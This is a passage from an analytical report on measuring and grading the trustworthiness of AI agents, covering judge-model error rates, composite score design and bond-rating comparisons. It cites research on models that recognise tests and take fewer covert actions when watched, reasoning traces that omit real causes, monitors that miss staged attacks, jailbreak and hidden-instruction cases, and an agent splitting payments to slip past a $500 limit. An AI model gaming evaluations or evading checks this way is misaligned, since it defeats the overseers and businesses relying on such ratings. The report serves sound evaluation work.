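The judge flags 2.8% of checkpoints, but only 80 of the 278 flags (about 29%) are correct. Most flags are false alarms because there are 99 clean checkpoints for every violation.

Now suppose the operator halves the agent's violations to 50. The judge catches 40 of them and raises 199 false alarms, so the pass rate rises from 97.2% to 97.6%. An agent with no violations would pass 98% of its checkpoints, which is less than one percentage point above the original agent, which broke a rule at one checkpoint in a hundred.

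Switching judges can change the pass rate more than a real improvement in the agent does. If the original agent still committed 100 violations but the issuer switched to a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, the pass rate would rise to 97.7%, slightly higher than when the agent actually halved its violations.

An issuer that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true violation rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

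In the example this gives (0.0278 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or 1%, the correct answer. But the result is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the issuer took that rate to be 2.5% instead of 2%, the formula would give 0.36%, about a third of the correct answer. To measure a 2% false-alarm rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the issuer would need people to label about 12,000 clean checkpoints. With 300, the margin of error is about ±1.6 percentage points.

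*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gives a real example of a judge with too many false alarms. The study covered agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, in settings that included a medical practice and a university registrar's office. A person labelled 855 pairs of responses, one with memory and one without, and found that 177 of the responses with memory were unsafe. The judge caught 175 of these, but it also flagged 112 of the 678 safe responses with memory, so 39% of its flags were wrong. If the same error rates held where only 1% of responses were unsafe, about 94% of flags would be wrong.

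The judge's errors also distorted the comparison between the two sets. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe responses without memory and 16.5% of those with memory. By the judge's count, memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points, from 13% to 34%. By the person's count, the increase was 11 points, from 10% to 21%. A judge can exaggerate the gap between two agents when one writes in a way that sets off more false alarms, and applying the same correction to all agents would not fix this.

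### How often judges and people agree

Most published checks of judge models report a simpler figure, the share of cases in which the judge and a person gave the same answer. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with text and images, Claude Opus 5.5's safety labels matched people's on 269 of 300 randomly chosen conversations (89.7%). People reviewed each disagreement before the final count, which may have raised the figure.

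Such agreement rates can mislead when failures are rare. If 1% of checkpoints contain violations, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that passes everything would score.

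People disagree with each other too. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators independently labelled 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 80.0% of them. A GPT-5.4 judge matched individual annotators almost as often, 78.1% of the time. When the two annotators agreed, the judge matched their label in 85.2% of runs. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a judge that labels harmful conduct in model responses, with a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people.

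These results suggest that a current judge model can stand in for one more human annotator on many questions, but they don't show that it can certify a rate of 1 in 10,000. If two people who read the same records disagree on one run in five, the definition of "unsafe" is too loose to support such a claim, whether a person or a model applies it. An issuer would do better to define the failure so that identifying it takes less judgement, as the refund claim does with its dollar limit and prior approval.

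How well a judge model detects violations also depends on the kind of rule. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of misconduct by coding agents, three annotators labelled each of 200 cases and the majority decided. Three judge models' labels closely matched the human ones on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had damaged its working environment. The models did poorly at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through long logs and working out the combined effect. A refund agent that splits the refund for one order into two $300 payments presents the same difficulty for a judge model, but a short program that adds up payments by order would catch it every time.

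Human auditors can help measure a judge's errors, but they have to review checkpoints that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. In the example of 10,000 checkpoints, an auditor who reviewed all 278 flags would find the 198 false alarms but none of the 20 missed violations, which are among the 9,722 checkpoints that passed. A random sample of 500 of those would contain one missed violation on average. Mnemom's registry entry lists a tool for reporting false alarms and misses by its detection rules. Such reports can improve the rules, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate, and an operator has more reason to report a false alarm than a violation that nobody noticed.

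Pallikala and Hariprasad set a target kappa of 0.70 for agreement between their two human raters when the raters score benchmarks. An issuer could require the same level of agreement between its auditors, and publish the kappa they reach, before it uses their labels to test a judge.

### What a reasoning trace leaves out

Even a perfect judge can read only the trace it receives, and many agents do not show one. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents in the Index displayed detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Another six showed summaries of the reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Mnemom acknowledges that its protocol cannot analyse models whose reasoning is hidden. It also assigns a fixed confidence value to each source of traces: 1.0 for Anthropic's models, 0.9 for OpenAI's and Google's, and 0.3 when the software has to search the response for text that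 looks like reasoning. These values appear to describe how well the software can find the trace. They do not measure whether the trace accurately describes what produced the action.

When a trace is available, judge models score it much as people do. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two judge models and three people score the reasoning and the final answer separately on 80 examples. Agreement between the models and the people on whether a text was unsafe, measured by kappa, was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final answers. The sample was balanced, so it is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect when violations are rare. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) used GPT-4o to score how far agents rationalised breaking a rule. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three annotators on 92.3% of 300 traces, after the researchers had refined the scoring instructions on 50 difficult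 cases.

Both studies tested whether judges and people interpret the same text alike, but judges and people could all agree on a trace that omits the real cause of an action. There is evidence that models can carry information that does not appear in their text. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a review of research on how to study the insides of language models, cites work in which researchers could read the distinction between testing and real use from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They could do this even when the distinction had a weak or variable link to anything the model wrote.

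That finding concerns one kind of information, and an issuer can't use it to determine how often a refund agent's trace would omit what led to a bad payment. But it does make a clean trace poor evidence that the agent behaved properly. A trace that contains a plan to exceed the limit is still useful because it can alert the shop before any money leaves. For the rating, the issuer should match traces against payments and count how many improper payments followed a trace that the judge had passed.

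### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Controlled tests can be unreliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. An agent that follows the $500 limit more carefully in tests than in the shop would get a better grade than it deserves.

Models are fairly good at spotting tests when researchers ask them to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and real deployments. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The leading closed models also scored well above chance. On transcripts from some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability above 0.83 that they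 were looking at a test.

The models also responded to different clues. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often relied on how realistic the task was, while the Claude and Gemini models relied more on explicit signs of an evaluation. A test that looks real to one model may therefore look artificial to another, which could bias a comparison between agents built on different models.

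Recognising a test does not by itself change what an agent does. *Xeno-Interpretability* points to experiments in which recognising a test and behaving differently because of it varied partly independently. But it also cites research on evaluations for scheming, in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. Some of the good behaviour in those evaluations therefore depended on the model recognising that it was being tested.

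Issuers can measure whether a model detects that it is being tested in two ways, both used in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute. The unprompted method counts how often the model mentions, in its reasoning or output, that it is in a test. The prompted method asks the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. For comparison, the institute collected records of its staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, which let the researchers separate clues in the task from clues in the software environment around it.

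Better software environments cannot remove clues in the task itself that suggest a test. The institute notes that many dangerous situations arise only in high-stakes work that people do not yet give to models, so a model given such work could reasonably suspect a test. The problem should be smaller for a refund agent, because the tester can start from genuine requests and change only the approval.

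The unprompted method can miss a model that recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the Beam language model compared how often Beam mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so in live traffic. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. The developer treats a high rate as a sign that a test is unrealistic, but warns that a low rate is not evidence that the model is unaware.

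Issuers can still use test results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that they should limit the claims they draw from tests when an agent may behave differently in deployment. The paper offers a procedure for this, which has not yet had a full trial with an AI company. For the refund agent, an issuer could report that it accepted 1% of forged approvals in staged tests and give the rate from real requests separately. If the two rates differ for similar requests, the issuer should base the grade on the rate from real requests and investigate the difference.

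### Grading the depth of an audit

Two agents can receive the same grade based on very different evidence. One issuer may have read the developer's website, while another may have spent six months comparing payments with approvals. A buyer who sees only the grade cannot tell what evidence the issuer used.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a separate scale for the depth of an audit, with four AI Assurance Levels designed for companies that build the most advanced models. At the first level, limited assurance, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system. They can query several versions of the model through its programming interface and receive a small amount of non-public information.

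Moderate assurance takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. Auditors get samples of the training and testing logs and partial access to the inner workings of several systems. They interview staff, read unredacted safety documents and can switch off safeguards to see what the systems do without them. High assurance, the third level, takes years. Auditors get full access to the systems and may examine any area that concerns them.

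Most agent issuers could not use these levels as they stand. The shop rents its model from another company and cannot give anyone full access to it. An issuer could still borrow the idea by stating beside each grade how long it observed the agent, which records it could see, and who chose those records. For the refund claim, complete payment and approval records would probably be more useful than access to the model's internals.

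An issuer that prints an assurance level next to a letter grade has to keep readers from confusing the two. The level describes how closely the auditors examined the agent, so they could examine an agent at the third level and conclude that it is unsafe and deserves a D.

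## Scoring the components and combining them

An issuer that has gathered verdicts, payment logs and test results has a mix of counts, dates and percentages. To turn them into one number, it has to define each component, put the components on the same scale, weight them, decide how quickly to discount old evidence, and choose a rule for combining the results. It should then state how much evidence the number is based on. Two honest issuers with identical records can rank the same agents differently if they make these choices differently.

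### Mnemom's five components

Garden's *Building Trust Infrastructure for the Agentic Economy* describes Mnemom's score as a number from 0 to 1,000 with five weighted components. The weights come from Garden's earlier article on the company's cryptographic records.

| Component | Weight | Most points | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity ratio | 40% | 400 | Conduct: the share of scored checkpoints that pass |
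| Compliance, with exponential decay | 20% | 200 | Conduct: violations, with recent ones counting more |
| Drift stability | 20% | 200 | Consistency with the agent's own earlier behaviour |
| Trace completeness | 10% | 100 | Record-keeping: how much of the agent's work left a usable trace |
| Coherence compatibility | 10% | 100 | Fit between the agent's values and those of other agents |

The last column is partly an interpretation of the names. Garden's articles give no formula for any component and no decay rate, and they don't specify whether a "review needed" verdict counts as a pass. According to Mnemom's registry entry, software that connects to the company's server can read the scoring rubric and its version number, which goes up when the method changes. A buyer who relies on a grade should note that number, because a new method can change an agent's score even when the agent has done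 nothing new.

Only 600 of the 1,000 points depend on whether the agent behaved well. An agent that failed every check could in principle still score 400 points by failing consistently, keeping perfect records and sharing the values of its fellow agents. Mnemom would probably block such an agent before it reached that score, since it can contain an agent automatically after a run of violations.

Drift stability is the oddest of the five components as a measure of trust, because stability is only desirable in an agent that behaved well to begin with. Suppose one refund agent wrongly pays 10% of large requests every month, while another starts at 10% and falls to 2% after its operator fixes the instructions. The first agent has not drifted, but the second loses points for improving if the issuer counts any change as drift. An issuer could count only changes for the worse, or leave drift out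 of the total and use it as a signal to review the agent again.

Trace completeness would also be more useful to a buyer as a separate line giving the share of activity on record than as part of the total. A full record makes the integrity ratio more believable, but it doesn't improve the agent's conduct. Coherence matters to someone assembling a team of agents, but not to a shop that runs one refund agent.

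The judge's mistakes also affect the integrity ratio. Garden (2026), in *Building a Live Adversarial Arena for AI Safety Testing*, reports that Mnemom's system detected 91.8% of more than 3,200 staged attacks. Each similar miss on a live agent would count as a pass in the ratio.

Only the checkpoints that Mnemom has analysed count towards the score. The response format in Glama's listing also has fields for the number of checkpoints, a confidence value and whether the agent is eligible for a rating. An eligibility field suggests that Mnemom requires a minimum amount of evidence, but the listing does not give the minimum for a single agent. (Mnemom's separate team ratings need ten assessments.)

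Mnemom can also remove violations from the score after counting them. Garden describes a developer who gives an agent a new tool but forgets to add it to the alignment card. When the agent uses the tool, Mnemom flags a violation and the rating falls. Under the old rules, the rating stayed low even after the developer corrected the card. Now Mnemom can reclassify such violations as "card gaps", meaning errors in the card, and recalculate the score without them. A tool that the gateway doesn't recognise gets a grace period, 24 hours by default, before its use counts against the agent.

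This is fair to a forgetful developer. But an agent with no violations and an agent with 40 reclassified ones could now have the same score, so the issuer should publish how many it has reclassified. Garden also describes the old damage as permanent, which is puzzling because compliance is supposed to decay. The decay may have been very slow, or the same violations may also have lowered the integrity ratio, for which he mentions no decay.

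### Putting the components on one scale

Before an issuer can add components, it has to convert them to a common scale. HCS-25, a draft standard from Hashgraph Online (HOL), converts each signal from marketplaces, benchmarks, uptime probes and other outside sources to a score from 0 to 100. In the sample record in HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, an uptime of 0.997 becomes 99.7, a score of 0.86 on simple maths questions becomes 86, and a rating of 1,462 from Ethos, an outside credibility service, becomes 73.1. The Ethos result matches dividing by 2,000. Dividing by 1,500 would have given 97.5.

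Pass rates need conversion even though they already run from 0 to 1, because the differences between rare failure rates take up very little of that scale. An agent that fails one check in 10,000 has a pass rate of 0.9999, and one that fails one check in 100 has a pass rate of 0.99. If the pass rate has a weight of 40% in a score out of 1,000, the two agents' scores differ by only about 4 points, although one fails a hundred times as often as the other.

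An issuer that cares about rare failures could use a logarithmic scale, which treats each tenfold change in the failure rate as an equal step. A rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower might score 1.00, 1 in 1,000 would score 0.67, 1 in 100 would score 0.33, and 1 in 10 would score 0. This scale suits the refund claim much better than a plain pass rate, because the shop wants to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000.

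### Letting old evidence fade

Agents change, so last week's conduct is usually a better guide to next week's than last year's. Exponential decay handles this with one number, the half-life h. An event that happened t days ago gets a weight of

weight = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

With a half-life of 30 days, a violation counts in full on the day it happens, half as much after 30 days and one-eighth as much after 90. To get a compliance score, the issuer can multiply each result (1 for a pass, 0 for a violation) by its weight, add up the products and divide by the sum of the weights.

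A short half-life lets the score react quickly but discards more evidence. For the shop with 200 refund requests a day, a decaying record with a 30-day half-life carries about as much statistical information as 17,300 equally weighted requests, close to the 18,000 in the 90-day rating period. With a 7-day half-life, the figure is about 4,000. An agent that only just met the claim of 1 failure in 10,000 would average 0.4 failures in 4,000 requests, so its record would usually look the same as that of an agent that never fails.

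Whether an idle agent's score changes depends on how the issuer applies the decay. In the weighted average above, passes and violations fade at the same rate, so the score stays the same. If the issuer instead starts every agent at 1.00 and subtracts a fading penalty for each violation, the score rises while the agent is idle. A penalty of 0.20 shrinks to 0.025 after 90 days, even if the agent has handled no requests since the violation. The operator of a misbehaving agent could then largely restore its score by switching it off for three months. Garden does not say which method Mnemom uses.

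A small reputation project takes the opposite approach in *S04 — Reputation*, where an agent's score decays only while the agent is inactive and any activity resets the timer. Offences such as fraud lower the score separately. The decay per period is 5% for carrying out tasks, 3% for commissioning them and 10% for settling disputes. The stated reason is that old data deserves less confidence. That is true, but a buyer who sees a falling score can't tell whether the agent has been idle or caught cheating. Keeping the score fixed during inactivity and lowering the reported confidence instead would avoid that confusion.

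No single half-life suits every failure event. A shop learns little from a late refund six months ago, but it would still want to know if the agent had sent $50,000 to a fraudster back then and nobody had found out why.

### When one good score makes up for a bad one

Every weighted average lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, an effect called compensation. The two agents below and their scores are invented for illustration.

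| Component | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity ratio | 40% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Compliance | 20% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Drift stability | 20% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Trace completeness | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coherence compatibility | 10% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| **Total out of 1,000** | | **947** | **960** |

Agent B scores 13 points higher than Agent A, even though B fails 10% of its integrity checks and A fails 2%. B loses 32 points to A for the extra failures but gains 10 on compliance, 20 on drift stability and 15 on coherence.

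Under these weights, an agent can offset one percentage point of failed checks with two points of drift stability or four of coherence, a trade that few people hiring a refund agent would knowingly accept.

Whether B could exist under Mnemom's rules depends on what compliance counts, because B has a perfect compliance score but fails a tenth of its checks. B could exist if compliance covered only forbidden actions while the integrity ratio also fell when an agent merely reasoned about them, or if B's failures were all too old to still affect its compliance score. Mnemom's export tool handles integrity verdicts and verification results as separate items, which is consistent with the two components drawing on different records but doesn't prove it.

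If both components counted the same failures, B's compliance might also be 0.90. Its total would then be 940, and A would lead. B leads only if its compliance is above 0.935. B's profile is therefore consistent with the components' names and weights, but only their exact definitions could show whether it can occur. B's other perfect scores are compatible with its failures, because an agent can fail one check in ten every week, keep complete records of the failures, and have the same declared values as the agents around it.

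A common remedy for compensation is the weighted geometric mean. The issuer raises each component to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so one very low component sharply lowers the total. If an agent scored 0.10 on integrity and 1.00 on everything else, the ordinary weighted average would be 640 and the geometric mean 398. If it scored zero on integrity, the geometric mean would be zero.

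Using the geometric mean makes almost no difference for A and B, which get 946 and 959, because the two methods give nearly the same result when all the component scores are close to 1. Agents in commercial use will mostly have scores that high, so the remedy has little effect in the cases where an issuer would most need it.

Plain multiplication is harsher. IETF's *TrustChain Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft, multiplies measures of an agent's connectivity, the integrity of its record chain and the diversity of its interactions. If an issuer multiplied all five scores without weights, A would get 712 and B 900. B's lead grows because A falls slightly short on four components and B on only one.

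Two other changes do put A ahead. One is the logarithmic scale described earlier, which gives A's 2% failure rate a score of 0.23 and B's 10% a score of zero. The other is a cap, which limits the total while a chosen component is too low. In this example, the total cannot exceed 700 when integrity is below 0.95.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 947 | 960 | B |
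| Weighted geometric mean | 946 | 959 | B |
| Unweighted product | 712 | 900 | B |
| Weighted average, integrity on a logarithmic scale | 648 | 600 | A |
| Weighted average with a cap of 700 | 947 | 700 | A |

An issuer can also choose not to combine the scores. *S04 — Reputation* keeps its three domains separate and states that a high score for carrying out tasks does not compensate for a low one in settling disputes. A buyer then has more to read, and software needs a rule for each domain instead of one threshold.

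### AgentAudit's cap, and what averaging does to it

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap for this reason. The system, built under an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, examines the full record of a task after the agent has finished and gives ten scores from 0 to 100.

| Component | Weight | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | 15% | Whether the user's request survived unaltered |
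| Tool correctness | 15% | Whether the tools returned true information |
| Planner | 10% | Whether the plan was logical |
| Tool selection | 10% | Whether the agent chose suitable tools |
| Tool invocation | 10% | Whether it gave them the right inputs |
| Alignment | 10% | The quality of its reasoning about harmful requests |
| Memory | 8% | Whether it recalled the right facts |
| Tool faithfulness | 8% | Whether its answer matched what the tools returned |
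| Security | 8% | Resistance to six kinds of attack |
| Execution integrity | 6% | How closely it followed the expected steps |

Several of these measure competence more than trustworthiness. Tool correctness does not measure the agent's conduct at all, since an agent loses points for honestly repeating a false result from a tool that somebody has tampered with. AgentAudit's execution integrity is closer to Mnemom's drift stability than to what Mnemom calls integrity, because an agent that checks the weather before booking a flight can lose points for the unnecessary step.

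Security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent that scored zero on security and 100 on everything else would average 92. Nag and colleagues prevent this by capping the total at 30 whenever security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower.

Because of the cap, if the same agent's security score rose from 29.9 to 30, its total would jump from 30 to 94.4. Parts of many component scores come from a judge model, and a disagreement of a tenth of a point could move the total by 64 points. An issuer could reduce this jump by lowering the cap in stages as the security score falls. Nag and colleagues also don't cap the total when instruction integrity is low, although they give that component one of the highest weights because they say a failure there invalidates every later stage. An agent with zero on instruction integrity and 100 on everything else would get 85. In practice, an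 attack that replaced the user's instructions would probably lower the security score as well.

AgentAudit's threshold would not help with Agents A and B, since B's integrity score of 0.90 is far above 29.9 out of 100. A cap must be set at the level of failure the buyer cannot accept, which may be a fraction of one percent when the agent handles money.

Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks, some of which contained attacks. They ran each combination once.

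| Model | Mean score | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | 30 | 99 |
| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 | 19 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 13 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 | 13 | 47 |

Even when a cap limits the score on a task, averaging across tasks can let high scores offset critical failures. GPT-5 was capped at 30 on two of nine tasks, an email containing hidden instructions and a jailbreak. It scored at least 90 on the other seven, so its average was 80.6. A reader who saw only that average would not know about the two critical failures. An issuer that wants critical failures to limit the overall rating must apply the cap to the final score.

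The two capped tasks also had different outcomes, though both runs scored 30. AgentAudit labels each run's behaviour as well as scoring it. It labelled GPT-5's jailbreak run "unsafe compliance", meaning that the model understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. It labelled the email run "safe by incompetence", meaning that the model avoided harm by failing to understand the task. Nag and colleagues make a similar point about Sarvam 105B, which complied unsafely on four tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B, which did so on two and failed to engage with five. A buyer would want to handle these problems differently, but the composite score does not separate them.

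Some labels contradict the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on the email task but was labeled as unsafe compliance, so either the label is wrong or the cap missed a violation. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 got the same label on a trip-planning task, with scores of 90 and 91, even though that task was a harmless control with no malicious instruction to obey.

These figures are too limited to support a ranking, since a single run can be lucky or unlucky. Claude Sonnet 5 came first, but it also judged every run, including its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a substitute for the Pro version, and its low score came mostly from trouble using tools. Nag and colleagues disclose all of this, and their results are more useful for showing how a composite score behaves than for comparing models.

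### What HCS-25 counts as trust

HOL lists seventeen "adapters", each of which converts one source of data and has a default weight. The heaviest by far, with a weight of 6, is a model's win rate in "arena battles", which are head-to-head comparisons between models. Marketplace job performance and "model tier", a capability tier set by parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model), each have a weight of 2. Most of the others have a weight of 1, including payment disputes and checks on an agent's real outputs.

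The default weights add up to 22. Benchmarks, arena battles and model size account for 10.5 (48%), and popularity, which includes repository stars and downloads, accounts for another 1.5. A larger model may well be more capable, but its size is no evidence that an agent built on it will keep to a $500 limit. Downloads mainly show that people have heard of the agent. A buyer could reasonably want all this information when choosing an agent, but none of it tests the refund claim.

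In practice the proportions vary, because not every adapter applies to every agent. Data from a marketplace counts only for agents on that marketplace, and leaderboard ranks only for models on the leaderboard. HOL adds up the available weighted scores and divides by the total weight of the adapters that produced them.

For example, a hypothetical agent scores 99 for uptime and 60 for checks on its real outputs, giving a weighted average of 79.5. When an arena score of 92 is added, the average rises to 88.9, though the agent itself has not changed. If its score for real outputs then fell by half, to 30, the average would be 85.1, still higher than before the arena score was added.

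Few composite scores let outsiders check how they were calculated, but HOL publishes its inputs and weights so that anyone can recompute a score. Its sample record gives a total of 87.4 and includes two results from the output-verification adapter, 92.3 for quality and 85 for coverage. Averaging those two and giving the adapter its listed weight of 1 produces a total of 87.0. The total comes to 87.4 only if each result gets the full weight, which doubles the adapter's influence. The difference is small here, but it means that an adapter's real weight can depend on how many results it produces.

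HOL's *HCS-25* page says that the method's catalogues of signals and adapters are still being assembled, and that each organisation that adopts it can publish its own weights.

### Where weights come from

The standard reference on combining component scores is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It mostly covers country rankings, but the same arithmetic applies to trust ratings. The handbook warns that the weights in an average determine how much a gain in one component offsets a loss in another, even if the builder meant them to indicate importance.

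Most agent schemes appear to use expert judgement to set weights. In the orderly method the handbook describes, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the components and the issuer averages the results. Nag and colleagues explain their highest and lowest weights but describe the numbers as defaults that still need empirical calibration. Garden and HOL give weights without deriving them. Expert weights are quick to set and need no failure data, but they are hard to defend to an operator who asks why drift stability gets 20% and not 10%.

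An issuer with enough history can fit the weights to outcomes. It takes the component scores of many agents on one date, records which agents committed the failure event over the next 90 days, and uses a statistical model to find the weights that best separate the agents that failed from the rest. A component that doesn't help predict failure, as drift stability might not, gets a weight near zero. This method is hard to use because failures are scarce. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures per component, so a five-component score would need about 50 agents that failed, all under the same definition of failure. Weights fitted to refund agents may also be wrong for agents that write code.

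A third way to set weights is by expected losses, which suits a buyer who knows what each kind of failure costs. Suppose a wrongful payment costs a shop $900 on average and a wrongful refusal costs it $30 in complaints and lost business. One agent makes 2 wrongful payments and 50 wrongful refusals in 10,000 requests, for an expected loss of $3,300. A second makes 1 wrongful payment and 100 wrongful refusals, for $3,900. The shop should prefer the first agent, even though it makes more wrongful payments. A bank that loses far more on each wrongful payment would choose the second, and a customer who cares only about refusals would choose the first, so no single set of weights can serve all three.

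Mnemom partly accounts for this outside the rating. Garden describes a separate risk assessment that gives heavy weight to compliance when the proposed action is a financial transaction, to coherence when it is delegating a task, and to integrity and drift when it is using a tool. The published letter grade uses the same weights for everyone.

### Testing whether the weights matter

An issuer can test how much its weights affect the results, though it can't prove that they are right. The handbook recommends varying the doubtful choices, including the weights, the conversion to a common scale and the rule for combining components, and reporting how far the rankings move.

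For Agents A and B, the simplest test changes one weight and scales the others in proportion. B stays ahead until the weight on integrity passes 48%. With equal weights of 20%, B's lead grows from 13 points to 44. A broader test draws thousands of random sets of weights, each adding up to 100%. If every possible set is equally likely to be drawn, B scores higher in about 90% of them.

By the usual standard, B's lead is robust, but B is still the wrong choice for a buyer who mainly wants an agent that passes its checks. Changing the weights tests only one of the issuer's choices, and both changes that put A ahead kept the weights the same. A sensitivity test should therefore also include caps and different scales.

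The test should also use the scores of real agents, because a component's influence depends on how much it varies between them. Suppose integrity ratios across a marketplace run from 0.97 to 1.00, while drift stability runs from 0.60 to 1.00. Integrity can then separate two agents by at most 12 points, and drift stability by as many as 80. Drift stability would largely decide the ranking, even though its official weight is half that of integrity. If every agent had perfect trace completeness, that component would add 100 points to each score and would not affect the ranking.

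Overlap between components has a similar effect. If one bad payment lowers the integrity ratio, breaks compliance and shows up as drift, it affects components that make up 80% of the total score. An issuer may want a grave failure to affect this much of the score, but should choose that deliberately.

### Reporting confidence beside the score

A score can look precise even when it is based on little evidence. If Agent A's 0.98 came from 49 passes in 50 checks, a 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate would run from about 0.90 to just under 1.00. At a weight of 40%, that range covers about 40 points of the total, three times the gap between A and B. With 5,000 checks and the same pass rate, it would cover about 3 points.

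Perfect records need the same treatment. An agent with no failures in 20 checks and an agent with none in 20,000 both have an integrity ratio of 1.00. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 14% for the first agent and about 0.015% for the second. Even 20,000 clean checks are too few to support the refund claim. An issuer would have to see about 30,000 requests without a failure to say, with the same confidence, that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

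Nag and colleagues give each of AgentAudit's ten scores a confidence value, which reflects how well fixed checks, text comparison and judge models agree about a run rather than how much evidence there is. They keep these values separate so a reader can see which component is doubtful. But even if all the methods agree about a single run, that doesn't show how the agent would do on the next one.

An issuer should therefore publish the number of checks, the period they cover and an interval for each component. If it uses decay, it should base the interval on the decayed weights, since a year of old records may amount to only a few weeks of useful evidence. If two agents' intervals overlap as much as those of A and B would with 50 checks each, the issuer has no good reason to rank one above the other.

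## Giving the letter grades a measurable meaning

An issuer has to decide where each grade begins before it can turn a score of 947 into a letter. It could start the A grade at 700 or at 950, and a buyer who saw only the A would find it equally reassuring. The letter becomes measurable when the issuer states how often agents with that grade fail and then compares that rate with how often they actually do. Bond rating agencies have published such comparisons for decades.

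### The record behind a bond grade

S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) follows the companies in each grade and counts how many default. The table gives average default rates for 1981 to 2024 and the highest rate in any one year.

| Grade | Default within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Worst single year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
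| AAA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% | 0.38% (2008) |
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% | 0.38% (2008) |
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% | 0.99% (2002) |
| BB | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% | 4.24% (1982) |
| B | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% | 13.84% (1991) |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% | 49.46% (2009) |

From A downwards, each step multiplies the one-year default rate by three to nine. An investor who accepts BB instead of BBB therefore knows to expect about four times as many defaults in the first year.

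These rates depend on what the agency counts as a default. Of the 145 defaults in 2024, 59.3% were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades investors to swap their debt for something worth materially less than they were originally promised. Without these exchanges, the total would have been 59. Records show whether a company missed a payment, but someone has to judge whether it is distressed and whether its new offer is materially worse. Even in the bond market, then, identifying a default takes some interpretation, and the agency has to interpret the term the same way every year for its table to be meaningful.

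S&P Global Ratings, like Morningstar DBRS, presents its grades mainly as a ranking. Its rating definitions (2025) describe an AAA borrower's capacity to pay as "extremely strong" and do not attach a percentage.

Rating agencies avoid percentages partly because default rates move with the economy. Only 0.25% of companies rated B defaulted in 2007, but 10.87% did in 2009. If an agency had promised in 2007 that B meant a 0.25% annual default rate, the actual rate two years later would have been more than 40 times higher. In 1982, companies rated BB defaulted more often than those rated B, which were supposed to be riskier. More recently, S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports that defaults fell by 19% in 2025.

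The top grades have a different problem, which is that the companies in them almost never default. AAA companies defaulted slightly more often than AA companies over five years. S&P Global Ratings attributes such reversals to small samples and says that both kinds of company are highly unlikely to default. The percentages in its tables of rating changes imply about 3,900 yearly observations of AAA companies over 44 years, with no default in the year that followed. By the arithmetic for clean records given below, the true default rate could still be about 0.08% a year, or 1 in 1,300, so this record would not be enough to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

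A younger agency can publish this kind of table without waiting 44 years. KBRA (2026) gives default rates by grade over one, three, five and ten years, using data that begin in 2011. Its ten-year rates cover only companies rated by the start of 2016, so they rest on much less evidence than its one-year rates.

### How far the comparison with bonds holds

Mnemom itself compares its ratings to credit ratings. Garden, in *Building Trust Systems for AI Agent Teams*, calls its ratings for groups of agents "Moody's for agent portfolios" and claims the "same rigor". That claim can be tested on five points: the failure event, the length of the record, the stability of what is rated, the severity of losses, and the legal consequences of failure.

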